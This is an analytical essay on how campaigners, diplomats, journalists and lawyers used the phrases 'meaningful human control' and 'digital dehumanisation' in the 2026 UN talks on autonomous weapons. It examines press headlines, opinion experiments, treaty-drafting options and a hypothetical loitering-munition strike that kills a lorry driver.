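On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented his changes to the draft, which included neither of the ICRC's paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty and "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, which had proposed its own ban on targeting people in 2023, regretted that deletion and called the text a minimum basis for moving forward. Switzerland and Brazil warned against weakening the text further.

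Delegations were trying to prevent more deletions, so a new prohibition had little chance, and very probably neither paragraph entered the report the group adopted the following night. Campaigners had already shifted their hopes to later treaty negotiations. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published before the session, Stop Killer Robots complained that states had not addressed anti-personnel systems and asked them to do so in those negotiations.

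### Where the word "dehumanisation" appears

The phrase "digital dehumanisation" has appeared around official diplomacy mainly in the campaign's own documents and events. In February 2023 activists held a global meeting on the subject in Costa Rica, just before the government hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons. The news agency Pressenza reported on the meeting and repeated the campaign's definition.

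The phrase also appears on a UN website, in Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* on military AI. The campaign defines the phrase there and asks states to develop strong norms against digital dehumanisation. Campaigners therefore put the idea before the UN, but no government had to agree to the submission. Varella's bulletin includes a quotation from an unnamed speaker about "AI-enabled digital dehumanisation in Iran and Gaza", but the bulletin comes from a member of the disarmament movement, not a government.

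The word "dehumanisation" is absent from the December 2025 draft. The ICRC makes the ethical case in terms of the "human dignity" of those attacked and the "moral agency" of those who use the weapons. Stop Killer Robots left its own phrase, "digital dehumanisation", out of its August 2026 paper for governments, although the paper demands the ban that the phrase was meant to justify. The phrase is also missing from the titles UNODA (2026) lists for the three events the campaign held alongside the group's 2026 sessions. The campaign may have judged that "anti-personnel", a term diplomats knew from landmines, would meet less resistance.

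The narrower term also excludes the submission's main example of digital dehumanisation, the Israeli army's use of decision-support systems in Gaza, where people reportedly approved large numbers of suggested targets with minimal checks. Paragraph 35 bis would not apply to those strikes because a person formally approved each target.

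## The two phrases in campaigning and in the press

Campaigners used the two phrases to reach journalists, voters and potential supporters as well as delegates in Geneva. Their message to people outside the negotiations changed a good deal between 2012 and 2021.

### From mistakes to dehumanisation

At first the campaign mostly warned that the weapons would kill civilians by mistake. According to Rosert and Sauer, when Human Rights Watch took up the subject in 2011, it was most interested in whether the weapons were "inherently indiscriminate". In 2019 the coalition was still warning of "tragic mistakes" that would shift more of the burden of war onto civilians.

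The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2020 Campaigners Kit* (2020) gives the goal as a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and calls retaining meaningful human control "the positive way of framing this goal". The two demands differ slightly, because Article 36's idea of control could allow some weapons that pick their own targets. The kit says the goal had not changed since the campaign began, but the coalition later replaced the total ban with a mixture of prohibitions and regulation. It kept the positive wording, which was vague enough to fit both positions.

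"Digital dehumanisation" joined "meaningful human control" in the campaign's language in November 2020. Samen's thesis, which codes the campaign's material by frame, finds a move away from arguments about IHL towards digital dehumanisation and intersectionality, the idea that racism, sexism and other forms of discrimination overlap and reinforce one another. Coding of this kind can show which arguments campaigners published, but not why they chose them or whether readers noticed. The papers that campaigners write for diplomats may not have changed in the same way as their public material.

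Campaigners gave some reasons for adopting the frame of digital dehumanisation. SGI, the Buddhist partner organisation, wrote that it presented the issue as a present-day reality instead of an abstract, futuristic problem. Far more people have been refused something because of an automated decision than have encountered an armed robot. Awais and Surana wrote in their guest article for Stop Killer Robots that the campaign could attract people from other movements and also teach its own supporters about other digital harms.

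*Killer robots*, a press release that Amnesty International UK issued with the coalition in late 2021, uses both phrases. It announced an advertising stunt built around a filter for Instagram and Facebook that imitated a weapon's face recognition and movement sensors. Shoppers at a large London shopping centre could try it on a big screen for two weeks. The main text of the release warns of attacks "without meaningful human control" and doesn't explain the words. "Digital dehumanisation" appears only in a quotation from Amnesty's Verity Coyle, who immediately added that it meant "reducing people to data points to be processed". Readers can guess roughly what human control is, but "digital dehumanisation" needs explaining each time, which is a handicap in a headline. However, the filter could put a shopper in the position of the person being scanned, and it is hard to imagine a filter that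 would do the same for a commander's duty of control.

### What the earlier campaigns had to show

The campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers could all point to an injury. Doctors collected figures on mine victims in field hospitals, and photographers took pictures of people who had lost legs. Campaigners also published studies to challenge the usefulness of mines to armies, and lists of the governments that opposed a ban. A few years later they argued against cluster munitions by comparing the unexploded bomblets to mines. Blinding lasers had hardly any victims yet, but people could imagine going blind.

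Autonomous weapons leave no characteristic wound. A bullet from a sentry gun does the same damage whether a person or a computer aimed it. A drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that a pilot controls, and a software update could turn one into the other.

Campaigners nevertheless began with the argument that had worked for mines, that the weapon cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Rosert and Sauer thought this was a mistake, partly because better software might one day refute the argument. It also implies that killing soldiers with the weapons is acceptable, and makes it easier for governments to settle for restrictions on where armies use them, for example only on the high seas or in "kill boxes", areas marked out in advance where few civilians are likely to be. They advised campaigners to make "retaining meaningful human control to preserve human dignity" the core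 of the message.

They accepted that dignity has little influence in the CCW, which deals with IHL. But they expected that the talks might move elsewhere, and argued that dignity already matters to governments in the General Assembly. Fourteen months after their article appeared, the coalition adopted "digital dehumanisation", which was close to what they had recommended, though the coalition credited its members.

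The laser ban is probably a better precedent for this message than the landmine ban, because it protects soldiers. It came about with much less public campaigning. Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings of experts on the medical, technical and legal questions. The United States at first opposed a ban but became one of its main supporters, and states adopted the protocol in October 1995. However, the officials in those meetings were discussing a specific and horrible injury, and someone who objects to the *process* of targeting has no such injury to show them.

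Since July 2026 campaigners have been able to name victims. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine by drones that were beyond their operators' control. The drones were looking for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its path and exploded beside people running for shelter, killing Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and 19-year-old Tetiana Bubynets. Moffett calls it the first reported case of such weapons being used against civilians.

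"Meaningful human control" applies well to this attack, since nobody could have called the drone off when people ran into its path. "Digital dehumanisation" is a poor description of it, because the software did not act on data about the three victims. They died because they were near something it was searching for, as has long happened to people near military targets. The campaign's older argument about mistakes therefore describes their deaths better than its newer one about dehumanisation.

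Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, offer another explanation for the lack of a treaty. They argue that the campaign's message "over-securitized" the weapons, meaning that it presented them as so grave a threat that the alarm became counterproductive. The phrase "killer robots" does make a weapon sound like science fiction, and governments have used that impression to argue that regulation is premature.

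But the choice of forum may explain as much as the slogans do. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the landmine campaign left the CCW after one failed review conference, in 1996, and that opponents of cluster munitions left after a single attempt in 2006. The campaign against autonomous weapons stayed through two conference cycles, and the conference of November 2026 was a third disappointment. Neither earlier campaign had to work under the consensus rule for ten more years, so one cannot conclude that better slogans made the difference.

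### What the newspapers printed in 2026

Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), a comparison of news coverage, lists 47 articles and posts about the November conference from 30 sources over twelve days. The main thing journalists took from the campaign was its name.

"Killer robots" appears without quotation marks in the headline of the Associated Press report carried by ABC News and in Foulkes's *Killer robots* (2026), for the American broadcaster NPR. Travers's *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (2026), a preview for the legal news site JusticeInfo, keeps the quotation marks. So does Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), for the technology site The Next Web, whose headline leads with accountability. The Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), stressed that the planned instrument "may not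 carry any legal obligations".

In Spain, Público covered the experts' September report in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026). The headline says that the UN has defined autonomous weapons but "dilutes" control of them. "Control" here can mean a soldier's control over a weapon or a treaty's control over armies, and both had just become weaker. Because of this ambiguity, a hurried reader could easily take "human control" for another term for arms control.

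Some coverage used the diplomats' language. Le Poidevin (2026) quotes the draft's phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report from March. She explains that it was meant to make the weapons comply with IHL, but does not define the phrase. Her article uses neither of the campaign's phrases.

The longest explanation came from South Korea, in Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), whose headline asks whether AI weapons will prove disastrous now that the bar for "human control" is lower. The article borrows a distinction from Pakistan's delegation between judgement, the assessment the law requires, and control, the ability to act on it. Its readers would have understood why the order of three words mattered in Geneva, but few other newspaper readers can have.

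Hankyoreh 21 also reported that the final report omitted four ideas from the June draft, which had required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what their weapons do. Russia, India and Israel had complained on 2 September that terms such as "explainability" were unclear, though a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Moon Ah-young of Peacemomo, a Korean peace group, said it would now be harder to find out what went wrong after an accident.

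The magazine gave the hypothetical example of software that has learned to recognise riflemen as people holding something long and thin, and so might attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. This is an effective illustration of the old argument about indiscriminate weapons.

The table covers headlines only, since many readers get no further.

| Article | Name for the weapons | What the headline stresses |
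| --- | --- | --- |
| Le Poidevin, Reuters, 3 March | Lethal autonomous weapons | Urgency, attributed to the chair |
| The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), 25 August | Autonomous weapons | Urgency, attributed to the UN and the Red Cross |
| Morales, Público, 11 September | Killer robots, in its own voice | Diluted control, in its own voice |
| Hankyoreh 21, 22 October | AI weapons | "Human control", in quotation marks |
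| Travers, JusticeInfo, 12 November | Killer robots, in quotation marks | A missed opportunity |
| ABC News, 21 November | AI killer robots, in its own voice | No firm commitment |
| Foulkes, NPR, 21 November | Killer robots, in its own voice | No binding rules |
| Stanciuc, The Next Web, 23 November | Killer robots, in quotation marks | Accountability, in a quotation |

None of the eight headlines contains "meaningful human control" or "digital dehumanisation". The idea behind the second phrase does appear in the summary of Moffett's article, on a blog run by a university press, as a warning about "dehumanising civilians by reducing them to data points". This is nearly the campaign's definition, but it mentions only civilians, whereas the campaign also objects to treating soldiers this way.

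Moral language reached the newspapers mainly through the joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC. The summary under The Irish Times's headline quoted their warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", but omitted the part of the sentence that identified the line as the autonomous targeting of humans.

One powerful organisation, the ICRC, kept using "meaningful human control". It put the phrase in the headline of its statement of 18 November, although the experts had settled on other words. The headline's verb, "preserve", implies that armies still have such control, which is doubtful after Zaporizhzhia, but newspapers could at least quote the phrase without explaining it.

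### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 people who had never heard of the Geneva talks encountered the question of human control through a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The department wanted Anthropic to let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by announcing that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

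Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely, language that Article 36 had tried to replace in 2013. His objection was much narrower than the campaign's. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough and lacked the judgement of trained soldiers, but he conceded that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. Someone who believes that killing by algorithm violates human dignity could not concede this.

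The department's position shows why campaigners want a treaty. No treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons, and neither does the Pentagon's own directive, so "every lawful use" would include many of them. The restriction was in a company's contract rather than in law, so a customer could avoid it by finding another supplier. Público filed its September article on the UN report under the tag "Anthropic", so at least one newsroom connected the report with the company.

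### Do the arguments change people's minds?

Polls suggest that the public already sides with the campaign. Rosert and Sauer cite surveys in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons (2013) and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI (2018). They thought people's reaction was mostly visceral, so an appeal to dignity would win support. Even Sharkey, who is sceptical of that appeal, granted that it might have "some campaigning advantages".

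A poll records people's opinions but cannot show which argument persuaded them. To test an argument's effect, researchers use survey experiments, in which they give different information to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers.

The most relevant study is *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka. They asked a large sample of Americans about autonomous weapons and varied what people heard about the risk of accidents, who would be responsible and the indignity of automated killing. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. They found only limited evidence that concern about dignity made people more opposed.

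This complicates the advice to put dignity first. The argument about errors may not last, but it seems to be the one that persuades people now. Support for a ban could therefore fall if armies convinced the public that the machines were accurate. An organisation that needs signatures this year might reasonably choose a different slogan from one that needs a norm to last fifty years.

In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied how science fiction influences opinion on autonomous weapons. Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons, but reminding people of such films had no effect by itself. If these findings are right, a headline about killer robots probably changes opinions less than either the campaign or its critics suppose, and the people it alarms may have been alarmed already.

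Horowitz had run two experiments in the United States in 2016. Support for developing the weapons rose when people heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and people were much more willing to use them when doing so would protect American soldiers. The 55% in the earlier poll had not been given either consideration, and a government that wanted the weapons would be sure to mention both.

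These experiments tested reactions to risks, rivals and films, but not to the phrases "meaningful human control" or "digital dehumanisation". They are also weak evidence about governments, because a respondent gives up nothing by changing an answer, while a defence ministry that accepts a limit may have to redesign a weapon it has already paid for. All three studies questioned Americans, whose government kept resisting a binding treaty even while polls found majorities against the weapons. In Geneva, the opinions of officials who can withhold consensus matter most. The officials who changed American policy on blinding lasers did so after years of expert meetings that most voters never heard of.

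## Are the phrases precise enough for a treaty?

Officials drafting an instrument in Geneva in 2027 and 2028 will need words that a commander can follow and that an investigator can apply after a strike has gone wrong. "Meaningful human control" has long been criticised as too imprecise for this. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, quotes the chair's report of the 2015 CCW meeting, according to which several states found the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear". The chair also recorded the view that it might be useful as policy but should stay out of the law, because it could make existing targeting rules more ambiguous.

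### Three states that agree on the words

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar then at Yale, imagines three states that all support meaningful human control. State X thinks a person must give informed approval to each action the weapon takes. State Y is satisfied if a person can watch and veto. State Z thinks the original programming provides enough control. All three could ratify the same treaty and then buy very different weapons. An American delegate implied something close to State Z's view in 2014, that people would of course control autonomous weapons because their creators are responsible for the programming.

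Some early supporters therefore agreed on a word but not on what it required. In a 2016 memorandum for delegates, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Human Rights Watch counted at least nine states that mentioned human control at the 2014 meeting and at least 27 a year later. They usually described the control as "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective". Some people inferred from the lack of opposition that the requirement was already customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. But custom arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and X, Y and Z would do different things.

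Longer definitions help, but they still leave room for disagreement. Crootof points out that if states adopted the three conditions of Horowitz and Scharre, they would argue about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful". She considers this productive, and it is, because an investigator can find out how many hours of training an operator had. But the new adjectives still need thresholds. In September 2026 the experts agreed on wording that governments could read in opposite ways. Turkey accepted it on the understanding that it added nothing to existing law, while Austria saw it as a basis for a new treaty.

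### Proving a breach

A government accused of breaking a vague duty can answer that it reads the duty differently. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance. An inspector can count the missiles in a silo, but a drone under close human control one day may be under none the next, after a change of software or orders. Nobody inspects armies for proportionality either, and the law of war depends mostly on training, military lawyers and investigations after the fact. The difficulty of inspection therefore matters less than whether a duty of control would leave records to investigate.

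Criminal courts need more precise wording. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. A commander charged with failing to exercise "meaningful" control would have an obvious defence, that the word is ambiguous.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that a duty of control would close the "accountability gap", because a commander who chose when the weapon fired could face direct liability for what it hit. Crootof disagrees. In her example, a trained operator makes an informed decision to use a well-tested and largely predictable weapon, but the weapon does something that seriously violates IHL. It is clear who was in charge, but international criminal law requires wilful action, and nobody acted wilfully.

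Crootof seems right about war crimes as courts now define them. Human Rights Watch also suggested that a commander could be liable for using a weapon without meaningful control even if it caused no unlawful harm, much as a driver can be guilty of speeding without hitting anyone. This partly avoids her objection. But speeding is easy to prosecute because the limit is a number, and an offence of this kind would need a more precise definition than anyone has yet agreed on.

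Crootof's own remedy is a system of "war torts", under which states would be held responsible for serious violations and compensate the victims. A vaguer standard could work in such a system because nobody would have to prove an individual's guilt, but states would still have to agree to let somebody judge them.

### Could a duty of control cause more harm?

Crootof mainly warns that a new duty of human control could weaken the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. She accepts a requirement of control as long as those duties serve as an "interpretative floor" that no reading of it may go below. She worries about definitions like ICRAC's, which demands full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. If this applied to every weapon, a commander might have to send a crewed bomber instead of a precision-guided munition that needs less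 explosive and endangers fewer people. She would reject outright any definition that puts control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians.

The example is a strong objection to ICRAC's wording but a weak one to Article 36's, since a person normally chooses the target of a precision-guided munition and knows where it should land. Her floor also covers soldiers and civilians together, although their interests often conflict. A munition that searches for targets by itself for six hours keeps its operators out of danger but may put everyone on the roads below at greater risk.

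States have sometimes accepted the outcome that Crootof wants to rule out. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare, even where the alternative is to shoot. The drafters feared that permitting one gas would make it harder to keep out the others. Campaigners can similarly argue that a firm limit on autonomy is worth having even if it occasionally excludes the safer weapon. Crootof has a stronger case if her floor means only that no amount of control excuses an army from taking precautions, and states could write that into a treaty in one sentence.

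### How air defence lowered the standard

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air defence systems, in which armed forces have automated the critical functions for decades. They argued that operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around them, and be able to question the machine's output. In practice, operators often lacked the knowledge or time to do this. Bode and Watts concluded that states had gradually come to treat this reduced role as normal, without ever openly deciding that it was enough.

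State practice may not make "meaningful" a demanding standard. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take account of how the parties apply a treaty, where their conduct shows that they agree on its meaning. If all the parties treat a supervisor with a few seconds to react as sufficient, that may become the treaty's standard for human control. A definition modelled on existing practice, like the one by Horowitz and Scharre, would start from that standard.

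Bode and Watts's evidence comes from one class of weapons, which armies use mainly to defend against fast targets, so it does not show that governments would accept equally little control over attacks on a town. But most of these habits of limited control formed before the word "meaningful" entered the debate, and adding it to a treaty would not undo them unless the treaty also stated what operators must know and be able to do.

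### "Excessive", "feasible" and "meaningful"

Defenders of the phrase can reply that IHL already uses similarly imprecise terms. Attackers may not cause "excessive" civilian harm and must take all "feasible" precautions. The CCW's own protocols define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations, which still leaves most of the judgment to the commander. Crootof adds the example of the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ban is clear in extreme cases but leaves room for good-faith disagreement about the cases in between.

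The analogy with proportionality holds in two respects. Both standards depend on circumstances that no drafter can foresee, and under both, courts would have to judge commanders by what they knew beforehand. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore made the second point during the September session when it said that the law is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. A munition that hits the wrong object would not by itself prove a lack of control, just as a high death toll does not by itself prove that an attack was disproportionate.

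Proportionality has more case law and military practice behind it than "meaningful human control" does. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court said, as an example, that soldiers may shoot a sniper on a porch even if a passer-by is hurt, but may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents. Armies apply proportionality using software that estimates blast damage and rules on how senior an officer must be to approve a strike with a given expected toll. "Meaningful human control" has no comparable judgments behind it, and the closest military practice is the one Bode and Watts criticised.

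The wording also differs. The rule of proportionality specifies two things to compare, expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage, even though they have no common unit, whereas "meaningful" does not specify anything to compare control with.

Proportionality also had hardly any case law when states codified it in 1977, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might acquire its own cases in time. But judges have found it hard to make the law of attack more exact. In 2011 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal treated shells that fell more than 200 metres from a military target in the Croatian town of Knin as evidence of unlawful shelling. The following year the appeals judges found no adequate basis for the figure, and a majority acquitted the two generals convicted at trial. If states want a number, they would do better to write it into the treaty rather than leave it to judges.

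Crootof also cites the dispute over landmines as an example of useful flexibility. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal as indiscriminate weapons, and the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. The dispute can equally support the case for a precise rule, because the general standard never settled it and the states that wanted mines gone had to write a ban.

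### "Control" in older law

Human Rights Watch's memorandum cites precedents from other branches of law. The oldest, and one of the best, is a 1907 Hague convention that prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them ceased to control them. Because the convention specified how long a mine could remain dangerous once control ended, it did not need to define control in the abstract.

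The Mine Ban Treaty also depends on control without using the phrase. It prohibits mines that victims set off but permits those that a soldier detonates by remote command, so a soldier may fire a directional Claymore mine with a switch but may not rig it with a tripwire. Control over effects played a part in the bans on biological and chemical weapons, whose use the General Assembly condemned partly because their effects are often uncontrollable. This reasoning is close to the ICRC's position in 2026 that a user must control what a weapon does, though not necessarily the machine itself.

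Courts have interpreted the word "control" most often when deciding whether a state is responsible for the conduct of others. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, organised, trained and equipped the rebels and, according to Nicaragua, selected their targets. The court held that this was not "effective control" of the operations in which the alleged crimes took place. In 2007 it confirmed that a state must control the specific operation to be responsible.

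Campaigners may like this comparison because it supports Article 36's insistence on individual attacks. If paying, training and equipping a force is too little for control over a particular operation, then approving a weapon's design and search area may be too little for control over a particular strike. But courts developed the test to decide whether to hold a state responsible, so a state avoids responsibility when they find it lacked control. In a weapons treaty, the lack of control would itself be the breach, so the same strict test would restrict the army more. A government that likes a demanding definition of control in state responsibility cases therefore has good reason to oppose it in a weapons treaty. The Yugoslavia tribunal had also preferred a looser test, "overall control", in 1999, so there were two standards even for a heavily litigated term.

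International environmental law is closer in structure. Human Rights Watch notes that it gives states a positive duty to control substances that could harm people they never meant to affect.

The phrase "meaningful human control" appears in one official interpretation of a human rights treaty. In a 2015 general comment on the right to life, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to such control. The comment is guidance, not a treaty. It is more exact about the police, who must remain "personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". A judge could apply those words to an automated border gun without first deciding what "meaningful" means.

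### Ambiguity as a way into negotiations

Crootof's best argument for imprecision is that states find it easier to agree on a principle first and on its content later. They could all endorse a right to life, for example, while disagreeing about abortion and the death penalty. The Geneva talks offer some support for this argument. Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that accepted the elements as a basis for negotiations, and a definition strict enough to satisfy ICRAC would surely have driven many of them away. On 3 September France reminded delegations that the draft was not a treaty and that they could refine it later, according to a United Nations transcript.

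A phrase left ambiguous now may stay that way, because under the consensus rule a government that accepted it for its ambiguity can block the sentence that would clarify it. Delegates can also replace one loose word with another and believe they have gained precision. The chair explained on the same day that he had changed "substantially" to "material" because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, but "material" seems no easier for a commander to apply.

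### Three ways to draft the duty

Before the rolling text, groups of states had proposed two rival models. Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and others proposed a sixth protocol to the CCW in 2022 and revised it in 2023. Their draft centred on meaningful human control and would have prohibited autonomous weapons that lacked it. The United States and several allies responded in 2023 with draft articles containing prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Australia, Canada, Estonia and Japan among the states that resubmitted these articles in 2024.

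The draft articles are easier to apply than Draft Protocol VI but would forbid fewer weapons. For instance, they would ban autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians. A prosecutor would know what that means, but such attacks are already illegal, and few armies would admit to buying a weapon for them. The parties to Draft Protocol VI would argue more about which weapons it forbids.

A *general duty alone* can cover every weapon and place, including technologies nobody has thought of yet, but it leaves commanders to guess what it requires. A *duty with listed measures* specifies what they must decide before launch. A commander who sets the limits in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, such as those on area and duration, usually leaves a document behind. But without thresholds, even a limit of a thousand hours would comply. The ICRC also pointed out that two of the measures debated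 in September required only that users "can" limit the weapon's effects or switch it off, not that they do.

*Fixed prohibitions* are the easiest to apply but also to design around. A one-hour limit would be needlessly strict for a weapon that hunts submarines in mid-ocean, and could be far too generous over a market. States can reduce this problem by setting different limits for different settings. The CCW's mine protocol already has a technical annex of this kind, which requires at least 90% of scatterable anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days and allows no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. An annex on autonomous weapons could require a new authorisation after a certain number of minutes in populated areas and allow much longer at sea.

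Each of these options also depends on which weapons the treaty covers. In his October analysis for EJIL: Talk!, the lawyer Aurel Sari doubted that the definition adopted in September settles this. Under the old wording, "functionally integrated", a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery would have fallen outside the definition, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new wording, "operating together", means much the same. Sari was not convinced, because in a network of sensors one device may find a target, a second may confirm it and a third may strike, and their roles can change from hour to hour.

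The definition also depends on what the components are *capable* of. Sari argues that, read literally, it could cover equipment that is not a weapon, which states might then have to submit to a legal review before use. This matters for the duty of control because a commander cannot limit a system's area, time and targets without knowing which components belong to it.

A definition could, however, fix some of the problems with the phrase itself. In a working paper, Sari (2026) notes that the Pentagon's directive defines an operator as a person, so an assessment reserved to the operator must be made by a human. If a treaty defined "control" as something that people exercise, the word order in "control and human judgment" would no longer matter.

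### Six hours, 400 square kilometres and a lorry

UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) describes realistic situations in which armies could use autonomous weapons, so that lawyers can test existing rules against them. Lawyers can test proposed treaty language in the same way.

Suppose a commander releases a loitering munition for six hours over a 20-by-20-kilometre area, set to attack military vehicles. Its target profile combines the heat, size and outline of an army truck. Photographs from that morning show few civilians on the roads. Nobody can contact the munition after launch because the enemy is jamming radio signals. In the fifth hour it dives onto a lorry full of flour and kills the driver.

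The commander's risk of a mistake grew with the length of the search. Suppose 30 civilian vehicles an hour come within range of the munition's sensors, and the software mistakes 1% of them for army trucks. If the errors are independent and no real target turns up first, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, in the first hour. Over six hours, or 180 vehicles, the same error rate makes it 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 84%.

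Whether such a mistake violates existing IHL depends on whether those who planned the attack did everything feasible to verify the target and limit the harm. The table shows what four other wordings would add if each were binding.

| Wording | Who owed what | Was there a breach? | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36: "meaningful human control" over individual attacks | The commander owed an informed judgement on each attack, within limits that kept it valid | Probably, from the moment of launch | Orders, traffic data, test results, means of recall |
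| United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Designers and officials owed commanders a weapon that let them exercise judgement | Probably not | Design and approval papers, the commander's reasons |
| 2026 elements: "control and human judgment" | The state owed direct or indirect control to ensure compliance with IHL | Unclear | The assessment before launch, the limits set, any data from the munition |
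| Ban on targeting people | The state owed a weapon that people do not trigger and whose target profile does not represent them | No | The target profile |

Under Article 36's wording, much depends on what counts as an attack. If each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC believes, nobody made a judgement about this one. If the whole mission is a single attack, the question is whether six hours was too long and 400 square kilometres too large. Article 36 has never given a maximum, but a commander who faced an 84% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle could hardly claim to have known what the munition would strike. There would have been a breach even if the munition had hit a tank. This is an advantage, because investigators could act before anybody dies, but they would need access to the orders for missions that went well.

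In a treaty, the American phrase would require states to build weapons that allow for human judgement, and this commander exercised judgement by choosing the munition, the area and the hours. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon should also finish attacking within the time and area its users intended, as this one did. The result might be different if the manufacturer had concealed the error rate, because the commander would then have had no sound basis for judgement.

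The 2026 elements cover the munition, because it chooses its own targets within a class. If another drone had supplied the image that led the munition to the lorry, Sari's question about networks would arise, and the state might dispute whether that drone was part of the system. As for the duty, the commander limited the type of target, the period and the area. The measures do not indicate that these limits were too wide, so an investigator would have to show that the commander could have anticipated the harm. A limit on the number of engagements, which Norway and Nigeria wanted back in the text, would matter for a swarm but would not have saved the driver, because a munition of this kind strikes only once.

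Investigators might also have little evidence. Article 36 (2025) had criticised an earlier draft for lacking a clear requirement that users adequately understand the system and its likely effects where they use it. But on 3 September 2026 the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the draft now required only that people *can* understand the effects. A commander who never read the manual could meet that requirement. The final report also lacks the July draft's traceability requirement, without which the army may be unable to reconstruct why the munition selected the lorry. If control is spread across an organisation, as Ekelhof describes, investigators would also need records from the intelligence staff.

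A ban on targeting people is the quickest to apply. The munition's profile represents a truck, so the ban does not apply and does not protect the driver. An engineer with access to the software could confirm what the profile represents in an afternoon. The ICRC's companion proposal, which would restrict the weapons to military objectives by nature, comes closer to protecting him. A profile loose enough to match a flour lorry would be hard to justify under that proposal, although it does not specify how many errors are too many.

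The example supports combining a fixed ban with a general duty. The ban could apply where a clear line exists, as it largely does for weapons that target people. For other weapons, the duty would need compulsory limits on area and time, and commanders would have to record before launch why they expected those limits to be tight enough. In this case, the commander would have had to sign a written estimate of civilian traffic. An investigator could then have compared that estimate with the morning's photographs and the software's test results without having to settle what "meaningful" means.

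### "Digital dehumanisation" as a reason and as a term

The lorry driver's death, like those in Zaporizhzhia, has little to do with digital dehumanisation, because the munition was not targeting people. In a treaty on weapons that do target people, the phrase could either explain why a rule exists or be part of what the rule forbids.

"Digital dehumanisation" works well as a reason for a ban on targeting people, because it explains why the ban should protect soldiers who are still fighting, which an argument about civilian casualties cannot do. Treaties often state such reasons in a preamble and then forbid something more specific. The Convention against Torture, for example, refers in its preamble to the inherent dignity of the human person, but its first article defines torture by severe pain, intention and purpose, so a court can apply it without measuring dignity.

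A preamble can also affect a case, because interpreters read a treaty in light of its purpose. If the preamble condemned reducing people to data in order to attack them, a judge applying the ICRC's paragraph 35 bis would have grounds to say that a target profile of rifles or mobile phones "represents" people. For the same reason, governments that want to keep such weapons would resist the preamble. Some were already uneasy with much milder language. In September, Israel asked to remove a reference to ethical considerations from the measures on command.

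"Digital dehumanisation" works badly as a term in a rule. An article that prohibited it in the campaign's sense would also cover automated loan refusals. If the article applied only to armed conflict, an army with a list of recommended targets could still say that a person had approved each name. An investigator would then have to establish whether that person's involvement was real, which brings back the problem of meaningful control.

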